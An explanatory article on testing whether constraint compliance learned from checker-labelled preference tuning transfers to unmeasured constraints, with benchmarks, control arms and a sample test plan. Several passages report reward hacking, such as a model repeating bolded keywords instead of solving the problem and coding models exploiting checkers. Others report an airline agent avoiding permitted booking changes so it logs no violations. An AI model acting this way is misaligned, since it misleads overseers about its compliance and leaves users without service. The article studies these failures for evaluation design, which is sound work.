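# Testing whether constraint compliance learned from preference tuning transfers to unmeasured constraints

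## What is being tested, and how a checker enters preference tuning

Language models usually get further training after they have learned to write, and preference tuning is a common form of it. The developer collects pairs of answers to the same request and trains the model to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. Suppose a model overruns word limits and drops keywords that users told it to include. A short program can detect both faults, so the developer uses it to pick the preferred answer in each pair. After tuning, more of the model's answers pass the program's checks. A colleague then asks whether the model will also follow a rule that no program scored, such as "do not mention competitors' products" or, if the model can make payments, "pay only people the user named".

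The higher score does not settle that, and explaining what would requires a few terms. A constraint is a requirement that an output or action either obeys or breaks. A checker is the program (sometimes a second model) that decides whether the constraint was obeyed; papers also call it a verifier or gate. A constraint is measured if its checker helped label the training pairs or compute the training reward, and unmeasured if no training signal scored it. An evaluator may still have a good checker for an unmeasured constraint, provided that checker was not used in training. Constraints come in types, which are templates such as "use the word W at least N times", so a new value of N gives a new constraint of the same type. Transfer is improvement on unmeasured constraints caused by training on measured ones.

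Scores on trained and untrained constraint types can move in opposite directions. In *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tuned a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on plain pass/fail pairs. Its score rose from 71.2% to 75.7% on IFEval, a benchmark whose constraint types were in the training data, and fell from 26.5% to 24.8% on IFBench, a benchmark of other types. This is only a hint, because each change amounts to about five test prompts, and both scores rose by about a point when the starting model was a Llama model.

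### From verdicts to training pairs

A prompt might read "Describe Lisbon in at most 100 words and use the word 'harbour' at least twice". The developer samples four answers, with enough randomness that they differ, and runs the checker on each. The first answer has 92 words and uses "harbour" twice, so it passes. The second fails because it has 140 words. The third is short enough but fails because it uses "harbour" only once. The fourth passes. The developer labels a passing answer as chosen and a failing answer as rejected, and stores both with the prompt as one training pair. If all four answers had passed, or all four had failed, the prompt would have produced no pair and dropped out of the data.

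Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, built pairs in this way for 31,751 prompts. They put up to five constraints in each prompt and sampled answers from five models. A chosen answer had to satisfy every constraint, and a rejected answer had to break at least one, so a prompt yielded no pair if all its answers passed or all failed. Depending on the model, only 6% to 26% of answers satisfied every constraint, and the models mostly succeeded on the same easy prompts and failed on the same hard ones. Among the fully correct answers, 54% had one constraint and 2% had five. The pairs therefore lean towards easy constraints, and a constraint on the developer's list can contribute very little to the training. Smaller projects lose prompts too. *Q-Reflector* (2026), which trains a model to judge whether an action on a screen had its intended effect,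 sampled five responses for each of 880 inputs and got 559 usable pairs.

Li and colleagues had a language model write a separate function to check each constraint. They kept a function if it ran and scored above 80% on six test cases, meaning it passed at least five. A language model had also written the test cases. An answer passed only if every function for its prompt accepted it. This is stricter than asking a model for one overall judgment, but if the six cases miss a flaw in a function, that function will still label every pair of its type.

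The two answers in a pair often differ in more than compliance. In the pass/fail pairs behind the Qwen result above, the chosen answers came from DeepSeek v3.1, a much larger model, and the rejected ones came from the model being trained. Similarity to DeepSeek's style would therefore distinguish chosen from rejected answers about as well as compliance would.

Because agents act in steps, the developer has to decide whether to pair single actions or whole attempts. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an agent that operates web pages while a checker passes or fails each step. Its method pairs actions from two attempts that reached the same page and then diverged, for example where one attempt set a priority field to Low although the goal specified High. The passing action becomes the chosen one and the failing action becomes the rejected one. Pairing whole attempts would penalize every step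 in the failed attempt, including the harmless ones.

People, rather than a checker, produce some constraint pairs. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Index SLM Technical Report*, name length control as a success of their preference tuning, but people constructed and annotated their constraint pairs by hand. A human annotator can reject an answer that meets the word limit by stopping mid-sentence, whereas a word counter would accept it.

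### What the loss contains

The usual way to train on such pairs is direct preference optimization (DPO), from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Earlier methods first fitted a separate reward model to the preferences and then ran reinforcement learning against it. DPO skips both steps and adjusts the language model directly, by making this quantity small for each pair:

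loss = −log σ( β · [ log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) ] )

x is the prompt, y_w the chosen answer (w for winner) and y_l the rejected one (l for loser). π(y | x) is the probability that the model being trained assigns to answer y given the prompt. π_ref is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy that is normally the model from before tuning. Each log ratio measures how much training has changed the probability of one answer. Zero means no change, and a positive number means the answer has become more likely. β is a positive number, commonly 0.1, that controls how strongly the method holds the model near the reference. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Logarithms are natural. Training minimizes the average of this loss over all pairs.

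Suppose that for one pair the log-ratio is +2 for the chosen answer and −3 for the rejected answer. The chosen answer is then about 7.4 times as likely as under the reference model, and the rejected answer about a twentieth as likely. The difference between the log-ratios is 5, which multiplied by a β of 0.1 gives a margin of 0.5. Since σ(0.5) is about 0.62, the loss is −log 0.62, or about 0.47. Before training, both log-ratios and the margin were zero, and the loss was log 2, or about 0.69. Because the margin has grown, this pair will have less weight in later updates.

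The loss is also 0.47 if the log-ratios are −1 and −6. In that case both answers have become less likely, and only the gap between them has grown. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis*, ran standard DPO on constraint pairs with β at 0.1 and found that by step 100 even the chosen answers had negative log-ratios on average.

More important for transfer, the formula includes only which answer won, not the constraint, the verdict or the reason. If the winning answer about Lisbon has 92 words and the losing one 140, the winner may also have fewer adjectives and no closing question to the reader. Favoring any difference that recurs across the pairs will lower the loss, whether or not that difference has to do with obeying a constraint.

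Wang and colleagues found a way to test this. In their example, a user asks for a Chinese answer in exactly two bullet points, and a model gives a good answer in three. That answer should lose only because of this prompt, since it would be right for someone who wanted three. So they took 146 failed answers from outside the training data and had another model write, for each, a prompt that the failed answer does fit. Under the new prompt, the failed answer should beat the one originally preferred. After ordinary DPO, the model's log-ratios put the answers in the right order in 99.3% of cases under the original prompts but only 6.8% under the rewritten ones. The log-ratios record which way training pushed each answer, not which answer the model would write. In a blind audit of 200 such cases, human annotators agreed with the reversed order 99% of the time, so faulty labels don't explain the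 result. Training mostly pushed against the failed answer itself, largely regardless of the prompt's requirements. Answers to IFBench prompts also grew from an average of 1,584 tokens to 5,920, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the model was covering constraints by writing more.

Whether DPO generalizes beyond its training data was already an open question in 2023. Rafailov and colleagues gave news articles to a model they had tuned with DPO to summarize Reddit posts. It did better than a model trained with reinforcement learning, and they called for more comprehensive study. Their test changed the texts but not the standard for a good summary, which is a smaller change than going from word limits to payment rules. In another experiment, closer to checker-labelled training, an automatic classifier decided which of two film reviews was more positive, and the same classifier then scored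 the tuned model. That design can show how well DPO optimizes a measured criterion, but not how it affects unmeasured ones.

### Reinforcement learning with the same checkers

Most published evidence on transfer comes from a different training method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which doesn't use preference pairs. The model writes an answer, and the checker returns a reward of 1 or 0. *STAIF* (2026) notes that the checker replaces a learned reward model. The most common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of answers to one prompt (16 in the experiments of Pyatkin and colleagues) and scores them all. It then makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely, and samples again from the updated model.

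DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, while RLVR scores fresh samples throughout training. If a model under RLVR happens to produce a trick that passes the checker without meeting the constraint, the trick is rewarded, appears more often in later samples and is rewarded again. DPO has no such loop. A trick enters its training only if a chosen answer already used it when the developer built the data, though DPO will then favour it like any other feature of the chosen answers. Evidence that models exploit checkers under RLVR is therefore a reason to suspect the same problem in DPO, but only experiments on DPO models can measure it.

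Pyatkin and colleagues compared GRPO and DPO on the same prompts with the same checkers. GRPO beat DPO by nine to ten points on IFEval, whose constraint types were in training, and by one to three and a half points on IFBench, whose constraint types were not. They report only one DPO configuration, so its settings may explain part of the gap. Even so, the choice of method mattered far more on measured constraints than on unmeasured ones, and a transfer figure from one method can't be used for the other.

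### Four things a higher score can mean

The developer hopes the model has learned a general habit of finding the requirements in a prompt and following them, whatever they are. But the model may have become good only at word limits and keywords. The checker's score on those two types would look the same either way. To tell the two possibilities apart, an evaluator leaves some constraint types out of training and scores the model on them afterwards. For an agent, the same test uses rules it never trained on.

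The model may also have learned to satisfy the checker without doing what the user wanted. Pyatkin and colleagues give an example from their GRPO training, in which the prompt asks for the solution to a sales problem about a flower shop and sets a minimum length, a list of required keywords and a number of highlighted passages. The output repeats the keywords in bold and doesn't attempt the problem. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, call it reward hacking when the checker's reward rises while performance on the intended task falls. They build on a 2022 definition by Skalse and colleagues, in which a stand-in for the true goal is hackable if one model can do better than another on the stand-in but worse on the goal. As an example with made-up numbers, suppose the checker accepts 60% of answers before training and 80% after, while the share of false passes among accepted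 answers grows from 10% to 40%. The developer sees a gain of 20 points, but genuine successes have dropped from 54% of all answers to 48%.

Moya and colleagues prove that developers using RLVR cannot, in general, find false passes from the training logs alone. Suppose the same checker is used in two cases, one where every answer it accepts is good and one where some are not. The checker returns the same verdicts in both, so training runs identically and leaves identical logs, and no monitor that reads only those logs can distinguish the two cases. Their proof concerns reinforcement learning, but the reasoning seems to carry over to pairs that a checker labelled, since the labels would also be the same in both cases.

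Detecting a shortcut requires information from outside the original checker. An evaluator can score the same outputs with a second checker for the same constraint, one that accepts honest compliance but rejects the shortcut. Or people can read a sample of the outputs that passed, which also catches shortcuts nobody anticipated. Running the original checker on new prompts does not help. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026), a GRPO study on coding problems, randomly placed audits failed to stop three runs from exploiting the checker. On problems outside the training set, the models from those runs exploited it in 49% to 62% of responses. Held-out accuracy did not reveal this, because it did not detectably differ from that of runs with almost no exploitation.

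The remaining explanation is avoidance, where the model breaks a rule less often because it has stopped doing what the rule regulates, even when the rule allows it. In *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, Yu (2026) reports that an airline agent trained with DPO on a policy checker's verdicts made no calls that would change a booking in 60 simulated conversations, so it had no violations to count. A model that writes text can similarly avoid violations by saying less. *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (2026) tunes a model to write patient summaries with fewer unsupported claims, and sets minimum standards in advance to guard against this. It considers a version of the model only if its summaries keep at least 95% of the original model's average length, lose no more than half a claim on average, and pass a quality check at least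 80% of the time.

In the test on left-out constraint types, avoidance can look like a general habit of compliance. An agent that avoids payments altogether will obey every rule about payments, including those it never trained on. The avoidance shows up in a count of the permitted actions the agent takes, or in a record of requirements that training never scored, such as whether the customer got the booking changed. The explanations can also apply to the same model, which may have become better at word limits and learned to pad its keywords in the same training run.

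## Choosing the unmeasured constraints and the models to compare

The evaluator has to decide before training which constraints to keep out of it and which other models to train for comparison, because mistakes in these choices are hard to repair later. Once a checker has helped label the preference pairs, its constraint can no longer count as unmeasured for that model. If a control arm (a model trained in the same way except for one ingredient) was never trained, later analysis can't replace it.

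### Degrees of "unmeasured"

Some constraints are much closer to the training data than others. Suppose the developer trained the model on "answer in at most N words", with N between 100 and 300.

The mildest test changes only the prompt, such as giving a model trained on questions about Lisbon one about Porto. The constraint is still a measured one. A gain in compliance shows that the model has not just memorized the training prompts, but it doesn't show whether compliance with other constraints improved, and it doesn't rule out shortcuts.

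A slightly harder test changes the value of N. Pyatkin and colleagues did this in one of their reinforcement learning experiments, training on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and testing on limits of 1 to 20. A model that always writes 15 sentences would pass all of those training prompts without using the number, but would fail when the limit is five. A gain on new values is evidence that the model uses the number only if those values are harder to meet by habit, so testing the model from the word-limit example at 500 words would tell us little.

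The next step is to test a new constraint type from a trained category, such as "at most N sentences". A gain shows that the skill isn't tied to one template, though the model may just have learned to write shorter responses. Including "at least" constraints helps check for this, since shorter responses make them harder to meet.

Testing on a new category, such as keywords after training on length alone, rules out an explanation based purely on length. But the categories people define don't always match the skills involved. *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents an open training recipe, introduces a test set called IFEval-OOD with 52 constraint types beyond the 25 in IFEval. One of them, which asks for a given keyword in the N-th sentence, is in a category called "sentence", although IFEval already has a category for keywords.

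A short program can check all of these constraints, but users also ask for many things it can't check. *Beyond the Trade-off* (2025) lists requests such as a letter "in an angry and sarcastic tone". *VerIF* (2025) treats only length and keywords as checkable by program, and they make up 22.3% of the constraints in its dataset. A gain on tone suggests that the training also improved compliance with constraints no program can check. However, a person or another model has to score tone, and a model judge may favour long or polished answers, which the tuning may also have produced.

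The test furthest from training uses new rules in a new setting. Yu trained an agent on banking and travel tasks and tested it on office tasks with their own rules. A gain on such a test comes closest to answering the question about payments to unnamed people, but an agent that has become reluctant to act would improve too. A new setting can also repeat requirements from training. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) describes training a small model with reinforcement learning on single requests, scoring its responses against expert checklists. After training, the model's score for retaining instructions over a conversation was 45.7%, up from 23.6%. The conversations were new, but some of their instructions may have resembled the checklist items.

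Results can differ a lot along this range. Li and colleagues ran DPO on plain pass/fail pairs and tested at four distances, using IFEval, IFBench, 200 instructions in which they had altered a constraint, and FollowBench, which a model scores because programs can't. For both their Qwen and Llama models, the score on altered constraints rose by 8.5 points and the score on FollowBench fell by 4.7, so an evaluator who ran only the nearer test, on altered constraints, would have reported a clear success.

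### How an unmeasured constraint gets into training

The held-out list may contain a reworded version of a trained constraint. For example, "mention W on three or more occasions" is the same requirement as "use the word W at least N times". The usual contamination checks can easily miss this because they compare whole prompts. *Optimsyn* (2026) describes three such checks, which look for identical passages, shared runs of five tokens, and similar embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning). *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compared 12,999 training prompts with five benchmarks and removed 27 prompts. None of the 27 matched IFEval or IFBench, and the filter kept similar templates by design.

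A better check is to separate the constraints from their prompts and group them by meaning. *ScopeIF* (2026) did this and found that the constraints in earlier datasets repeat a limited set of templates. If a held-out constraint is in the same group as a trained one, a person should compare the two. The evaluator can also run both constraints' checkers on the starting model's answers. If passing the trained constraint's checker largely predicts passing the held-out one's, the two constraints are too similar.

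Different constraints can also share checker code. "At most N words" and "at most P% of the words may be common ones such as 'the'" both need a word counter. If the counter treats a hyphenated chain as one word, a model that has learned to string words together with hyphens will score better on both. To check for this, the evaluator lists the functions that both sets of checkers call and has someone write new held-out checkers from the wording of the constraints. Agent tasks have the same problem. Yu's office tasks had a new rule set, but it shared two conditions and two tools with the travel tasks.

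Leakage through the chosen answers is harder to see, because it can happen without a checker for the held-out constraint during training. Suppose a strong model wrote the chosen answers, and 95% of them avoid mentioning competitors, compared with 80% of the rejected answers. DPO will then favour leaving competitors out, although nobody scored answers on that constraint. Published data carry this risk, including the pairs in which Li and colleagues used DeepSeek's answers as the chosen ones. Mixing answers from several models doesn't remove it, because the models can differ widely in compliance. In the pool that Pyatkin and colleagues used, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model obeyed every constraint more than four times as often as an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Running the held-out checkers over the training pairs shows whether the chosen answers pass more often than the rejected ones.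 Sampling both answers from the model being trained removes much of the problem, though the pass rates still need comparing.

That comparison works only for constraints that make sense without an instruction. For the others, the evaluator should search the prompts. Pyatkin and colleagues appended their constraints to prompts from an existing instruction dataset, and such prompts can already contain requests about tone or format.

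Developers often mix in general preference data to keep the model helpful. The labellers of that data probably preferred answers that followed the prompt, including on constraints the evaluator believes are unmeasured. Training a model on the general data alone will show how much of the gain comes from that data.

The starting model may have been trained on the test constraints before preference tuning began. *Learn the Directions, Normalize the Gains* (2026) uses a public Tülu 3 training set of 29,980 examples whose checkable constraint types come from IFEval. That set exposes a model to IFEval's constraint types even if the evaluator leaves them out of the preference pairs. The starting model may even have been trained on IFEval's prompts. Li and colleagues trained on 433 of the 541 prompts and tested on the remaining 108. The evaluator should search the starting model's published training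 data for the held-out constraints. If the data isn't public, the safest course is to write new constraint types and keep them private.

Finally, evaluators can leak the test through their own decisions. If a team tries ten settings and keeps the one with the best held-out score, that score has guided the training. *Tulu 3* designed its unseen tests separately from its development tests, and found that its choice of fine-tuning data had overfitted to the development test for precise instruction following. The team should therefore use only measured constraints to choose settings and stopping points, and should log every run of the held-out test.

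### Which models to compare

The starting model is the baseline. Comparing it with the tuned model shows how much compliance existed before tuning, but not which part of the training caused any change.

A second model learns only from the chosen answers, through ordinary fine-tuning. If it gains as much as the DPO model, contrasting those answers with violations added nothing. This comparison is essential when a stronger model wrote the chosen answers. It also matters for Yu's recipe, which starts DPO from a model already fine-tuned on compliant attempts and keeps a fine-tuning term in the loss.

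The most informative control arm keeps the chosen answers and replaces the rejected ones with answers that obey the constraint but lose for some other reason, such as a factual error. A model trained on these pairs still has the usual side effects of preference tuning on length and style, but its rejected answers don't show what a violation looks like. The difference between it and the main model is therefore the best estimate of what the main model learned from the violations. Suitable rejected answers can be scarce. Yu found enough for 73 pairs, compared with 113 for the main model, and had to train an extra model on 73 checker-labelled pairs to show that the number of pairs didn't explain the gap. The mix of tasks still differed, so it is better to match both the number of pairs and the mix of tasks in advance.

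Another control arm draws its rejected answers without consulting the checker, for example from all attempts that failed the task. If this arm does as well as the main model, the developer didn't need the checker to choose the rejected answers. But some of those answers will contain violations by accident. In Yu's experiment, 29 of 53 contained violations, so this arm received roughly half the treatment, and its violation rate fell between those of the other two arms. An evaluator who didn't count the accidental violations could mistake that result for evidence that the checker hardly matters.

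The last model trains directly on the "unmeasured" constraints, with the same method and number of pairs, to show how much improvement was attainable. Without it, a zero gain could mean either that transfer failed or that the constraint is too hard for a model of that size under any training. Because the constraints are measured for this model, it may have learned to exploit their checkers, so its score needs the same scrutiny as any other before it serves as a ceiling.

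### The transfer ratio

One number can summarize how much of the improvement carried over:

transfer ratio = (U_tuned − U_start) / (M_tuned − M_start)

U is the score on unmeasured constraints and M is the score on measured ones. If the measured score rises from 60% to 80% and the unmeasured score from 40% to 45%, the ratio of the unmeasured gain to the measured gain is 5/20, or 0.25. A ratio of 1 means that both scores rose by the same number of points.

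When the denominator is small, the ratio means very little. In *Tulu 3*, the DPO stage of the 8-billion-parameter model raised IFEval from 72.8% to 81.1% and IFEval-OOD from 17.6% to 23.9%. With IFEval in the role of the measured constraints, the ratio is 0.76. For the 70-billion-parameter model, IFEval rose from 82.1% to 82.6% and IFEval-OOD fell from 26.8% to 26.4%, which gives −0.8. That looks like serious harm, but the denominator amounts to about three test prompts. (Neither figure isolates the effect of checker-labelled pairs, since both compare successive stages of a whole recipe.)

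A subtler problem is that gains are hard to compare when starting scores differ. A rise from 10% to 20% doubles the score, while a rise from 80% to 90%, also ten points, halves the failures. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?*. After reinforcement learning on English maths problems, English accuracy rose from 74.8% to 79.2%, and average accuracy in ten other languages rose from 48.5% to 51.7%. The ratio of the other languages' gain to the English gain was 0.73 in raw points, 1.16 when each gain was divided by its starting score, and 0.40 when each was divided by the room left for improvement. They advise reading such ratios only alongside the absolute scores.

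Dividing by starting scores can also let one low starting score dominate the result. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied that formula, expressed as a percentage, to two models fine-tuned on worked maths solutions. The models averaged 45.3% and 45.2% on other reasoning tasks, but their transfer indices were 68.6 and 741.5 (the printed scores give about 86 instead of 68.6). The second model had improved far less at maths, so its denominator was small. Most of the numerator came from one planning benchmark, where the starting model had scored 10.7%. On the other three benchmarks, the average relative gain was slightly negative for both models.

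The ratio also doesn't show whether scores rose or fell, since two losses of four points each give a ratio of 1, just as two equal gains would. An evaluator should report all four scores next to the ratio and calculate it a second time with the violation-free control arm in place of the starting model. Without the second calculation, side effects of preference tuning count as transfer.

### A sample test plan

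A hypothetical company is tuning an 8-billion-parameter assistant that answers questions about orders and invoices. Every question has a known right answer. The company has twelve constraint types, each with a checker, and trains the assistant on eight of them.

| Category | Trained | Held out |
|---|---|---|
| Length | at most N words; at least N words; exactly N paragraphs | none |
| Keywords | use W at least N times; never use W; end with phrase P | use W before V; use W only in the last paragraph |
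| Layout | exactly N bullet points; a heading above every paragraph | none |
| Numbers | none | write every number in words; put the currency code before every amount |

The keyword constraints test transfer to new types of constraint in a trained category, and the number constraints test transfer to a new category. An answer without any numbers would pass a poorly written number checker, so the number tests use only questions about amounts, and their checkers require the amount to appear in the answer.

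Each of the twelve constraint types has 400 test questions that don't appear in training and use new values for N, W, V and P. Another 100 questions per trained type are for choosing the settings. Nobody runs the held-out tests until the settings are final.

The starting model writes all the answers. The team keeps a question only if the sampled answers to it include every kind in the table. Each trained model except the ceiling uses the same 2,400 questions, 300 per trained constraint type.

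| Model | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | no training | no training |
| Chosen answers only | right and compliant | none |
| Main model | right and compliant | right, but breaks the constraint |
| Violation-free control | right and compliant | wrong, but compliant |
| Checker-blind control | right and compliant | wrong, drawn without the checker |
| Ceiling (2,400 pairs from the four held-out types) | right and compliant | right, but breaks the constraint |

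The team trains each of the five tuned models three times, drawing new pairs each time. In Yu's experiments, the seeds changed only the initialization and the order of the data, so the spread between runs did not include variation from the choice of pairs.

The main metric for each held-out category is the main model's pass rate minus the violation-free control's, averaged over the two types and three seeds. The team also records the share of correct answers, the average length and both versions of the transfer ratio.

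Transfer has failed in a category if the main figure is below five points or its 95% interval includes zero. It has also failed if the main model's share of correct answers is more than two points below the starting model's, however high the pass rate. The test is void if the main model beats the violation-free control by less than five points on the trained types, because there was then too little learning to transfer. A category's result is void if the ceiling model gains less than ten points there over the starting model. If the keyword constraints succeed and the number constraints fail, the company may claim transfer only to new keyword constraints.

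## Testing on constraint types left out of training

The company in the sample plan now has its models and four constraint types that only the ceiling model was trained on. It still has to write test questions for those types and score every model on them.

### Building the test set

The training and test sets must differ in their constraint types, and a random split of prompts doesn't achieve that. *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) shuffled a public dataset of 95,373 prompts built from 54 constraint types and set aside 2,000 prompts for testing. With well over a thousand prompts per type, practically every type in the test set also appears in training. This split suited the paper's purpose of comparing training methods, but a gain on those 2,000 prompts is not evidence of transfer to new types.

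For example, a held-out constraint might be "put the currency code before every amount". Someone who didn't write the training checkers writes a checker for it and tries it on a few dozen made-up answers. "EUR 40" should pass, and "40 EUR" and "€40" should fail. "Invoice 40" contains no amount, so the checker should ignore it. The wording leaves it unclear whether a range such as "EUR 40–60" should pass, and it is better to reword the constraint than to resolve this in the checker's code.

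Next, the team attaches the constraint to questions that no model saw in training, and a person checks whether the constraint suits each question. "Write every number in words" makes sense for a question about a total, but it would ruin an answer that has to quote an order reference. A model that ignored the constraint in the second case would arguably be right, but the checker would still mark its answer as a failure.

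The team then scores the starting model before looking at any tuned one. If the starting model already passes 97% of the questions for a type, tuning can hardly raise the score. If it passes none, a real improvement may be too small to show. Such types need different values or a replacement.

Every model has to answer under the same conditions, including the answer-length limit and the system prompt (instructions given before the user's question). *SP^2DPO* (2026), for example, runs IFEval with a system prompt instructing the model to follow every constraint exactly. Its scores can't safely be compared with those from a study without such a prompt, although they can be compared with each other.

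The team also needs to make two scoring choices in advance. When a prompt contains several constraints, the team can count the prompts on which the model obeyed all of them, or count the constraints one by one. It can also score strictly or loosely. *SP^2DPO* describes a loose checker that also tries versions of the answer without the first line, the last line or the markdown emphasis, and accepts the answer if any version passes. An otherwise compliant reply that opens with a line like "Sure, here you go" can therefore pass. *VerIF* shows a difference of about three points between strict and loose scores for one model on IFEval, so mixing them could hide a real gain of that size or produce a false one.

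### IFEval and IFBench

IFEval, released in 2023, is the most popular test of this kind. It has about 540 prompts and 25 constraint types, each checked by a short Python function. Because the list is short and public, developers can train on it. Pyatkin and colleagues cite the technical report for Nemotron-4 340B, which describes generating training data from IFEval's constraint types. By 2025, some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval.

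Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench to find out how far that skill extends. It has 58 constraint types, none of which are in IFEval. One asks for a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, and another allows only words whose lengths are prime numbers. Some came from users who described constraints they had tried on chatbots, and the team wrote others to cover skills such as counting and copying. They kept only the types that a Python function could check. They attached most of these to real user prompts that had been held back from WildChat, a published collection of chatbot conversations, and people then checked that each constraint suited its prompt. The other 11 types are complete requests, such as counting from 10 to 50 but printing only multiples of 7.

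The resulting set has 300 prompts. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (Wei, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that 256 of them contain one constraint and 44 contain two. That makes 344 constraints, or about six per type, which is far too few to tell whether a model improved on any particular type.

When IFBench came out in 2025, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on it. Pyatkin and colleagues interpret the gap between IFEval and IFBench scores as a sign that models had overfitted to IFEval. The gap alone is weaker evidence of overfitting because they also chose IFBench's constraints to be challenging. A model trained on neither list would probably still do worse when told to use only words with a prime number of letters than when given a minimum word count. Comparing scores on the same benchmark before and after training avoids this problem.

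For training, the team wrote a further 29 types, which they call IFTrain and describe as separate from IFBench. The published lists do overlap, though. Both contain a constraint that puts a given keyword at the m-th word of the n-th sentence. Others are close relatives:

| IFTrain (training) | IFBench (test) |
|---|---|
| include a palindrome | include at least ten palindromes of five or more letters |
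| never repeat a word | repeat no word more than a few times |
| copy a span of text, located by character | copy a span of text, located by word |
| use one keyword once and another twice | use four keywords once, twice, three and five times |
| repeat the request unchanged | repeat the request with its first word changed |

Counting the identical pair, six of the 58 test types have a counterpart in training. If the 344 constraints are spread evenly over the types, about 35 of them belong to these six. That is too few to explain a gain of 20 points, but it could be enough to explain a gain of four or five. Anyone who trains on IFTrain should therefore also compute an IFBench score that excludes these types.

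### Varying what the model trains on

Pyatkin and colleagues ran several experiments to test which training constraints help. All of them used RLVR, and most used the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model after its DPO stage.

The first is the test of new values mentioned earlier. A model trained on values outside the test range consistently scored lower on IFEval than one trained on the test range. A model trained on a wider range that included the test values did about as well as the second model, and often better. So the skill depended partly on the values used in training.

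They also left out one constraint category at a time from training. Leaving out length or keywords lowered the IFEval score most. Leaving out letter case or format made almost no difference, and the model still reached 89.65%. This may not mean that the model learned to follow case and format constraints from training on the others.

Differences in the starting scores may explain this result without any transfer. Before this training, the model already passed 94.2% of the format constraints and 82.9% of the case constraints, compared with 79.3% for keywords and 68.6% for length. The team's final model, which trained on all the categories, gained about 5 points on format, 9 on case, 16 on keywords and 21 on length. Leaving out format could therefore lower the overall score very little even if nothing transferred to it. The team also scored the experiment on IFEval as a whole, which mixes the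 missing category with those still in training. Measuring transfer would require the score on the missing category alone, before and after training.

In a third experiment, the model trained on all 29 IFTrain types plus 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 of IFEval's. The IFEval score was highest with all 25, while the IFBench score depended much less on how many were included. Putting more constraints in each training prompt, up to five or six, raised scores on both benchmarks, even though IFEval prompts contain at most three constraints and IFBench prompts at most two.

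RLVR raised the final models' scores on unseen types a great deal. Tülu 3 rose from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench, although the quality of its answers fell. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gained between 14 and 15 points on each benchmark. The gains were uneven across the unseen categories. For Tülu 3, compliance with constraints on individual words rose from 7.0% to 48.1%, while compliance with counting constraints rose only from 45.3% to 53.1%.

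### DPO and GRPO on the same prompts

None of those runs used preference pairs. The most direct evidence on preference tuning comes from Pyatkin and colleagues, who ran a matched comparison of DPO and GRPO on 31,751 prompts. They ran it once from Tülu 3's SFT model, which had been trained only on example answers, and once from the model that had also gone through Tülu 3's general DPO stage. The prompts used constraint types from IFEval and IFTrain, so IFEval measures performance on trained types and IFBench on unseen ones, apart from the overlap described above. The changes in this table are calculated from starting scores given elsewhere in the paper.

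| Starting model | Further training | IFEval | Change | IFBench | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | none | 72.8 | | 20.7 | |
| SFT | DPO | 76.9 | +4.1 | 25.2 | +4.5 |
| SFT | GRPO | 85.8 | +13.0 | 28.6 | +7.9 |
| SFT and general DPO | none | 81.1 | | 25.5 | |
| SFT and general DPO | DPO | 79.7 | −1.4 | 29.3 | +3.8 |
| SFT and general DPO | GRPO | 89.7 | +8.6 | 30.6 | +5.1 |

Starting from the SFT model, DPO gained about four points on each benchmark, a small improvement that extended beyond the trained constraint types. GRPO gained more on both, but a larger share of its gain was on the trained types, with a transfer ratio of 0.6 compared with DPO's 1.1. The DPO run from the second starting model was odder, because its score fell on the constraints the checkers had scored and rose on the ones they hadn't.

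The fall may come from a difference in scoring. The paper labels the further-trained models' scores "strict" but doesn't label the starting scores. *VerIF* reports new measurements of 68.4% strict and 71.7% loose for the Tülu 3 SFT model, and 79.7% strict and 82.8% loose for the finished Tülu 3 model. Pyatkin and colleagues give 72.8% and 82.4% for the same two models, so their starting scores are almost certainly loose. If the further-trained models' scores are strict, DPO from the SFT model gained about 8.5 points on IFEval, not 4.1, and the drop of 1.4 points in the other run becomes a gain of perhaps two. But Pyatkin and colleagues also call this set of training pairs "strict", because every chosen answer obeys all its constraints, so the label may not refer to scoring and the table may be correct as it is. DPO's transfer ratio from the SFT model could be 1.1 or not much more than half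 that. The comparison between DPO and GRPO is safer because their scores have the same label.

The other weakness is that IFBench is small. With 300 prompts, a score of 25% is uncertain by about five points in either direction from the choice of prompts alone. DPO's gain of 4.5 points amounts to 14 prompts. GRPO leads DPO by ten prompts when training starts from the SFT model and by four when it starts from the other model. Testing the same prompts before and after training narrows the uncertainty, and the section on reading the results together covers how to calculate it. DPO probably helped a little on unseen constraint types, but these data can't establish that GRPO transfers better than DPO.

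They also don't show that the checker's verdicts caused DPO's gain. The experiment had no violation-free control arm, but the paper's other scores suggest what one might have found. Tülu 3's general DPO stage, which started from the same SFT model, raised IFBench by 4.8 points, slightly more than the checker-labelled pairs did. It used far more data, about 271,000 pairs according to *VerIF*, and some of those pairs may have concerned constraints. Still, a gain of four or five points on IFBench doesn't require pairs of the kind this experiment used. The DPO run from the second starting model is more informative, because that model had already been through general preference tuning. The checker-labelled pairs added another 3.8 points, though that is only 11 prompts.

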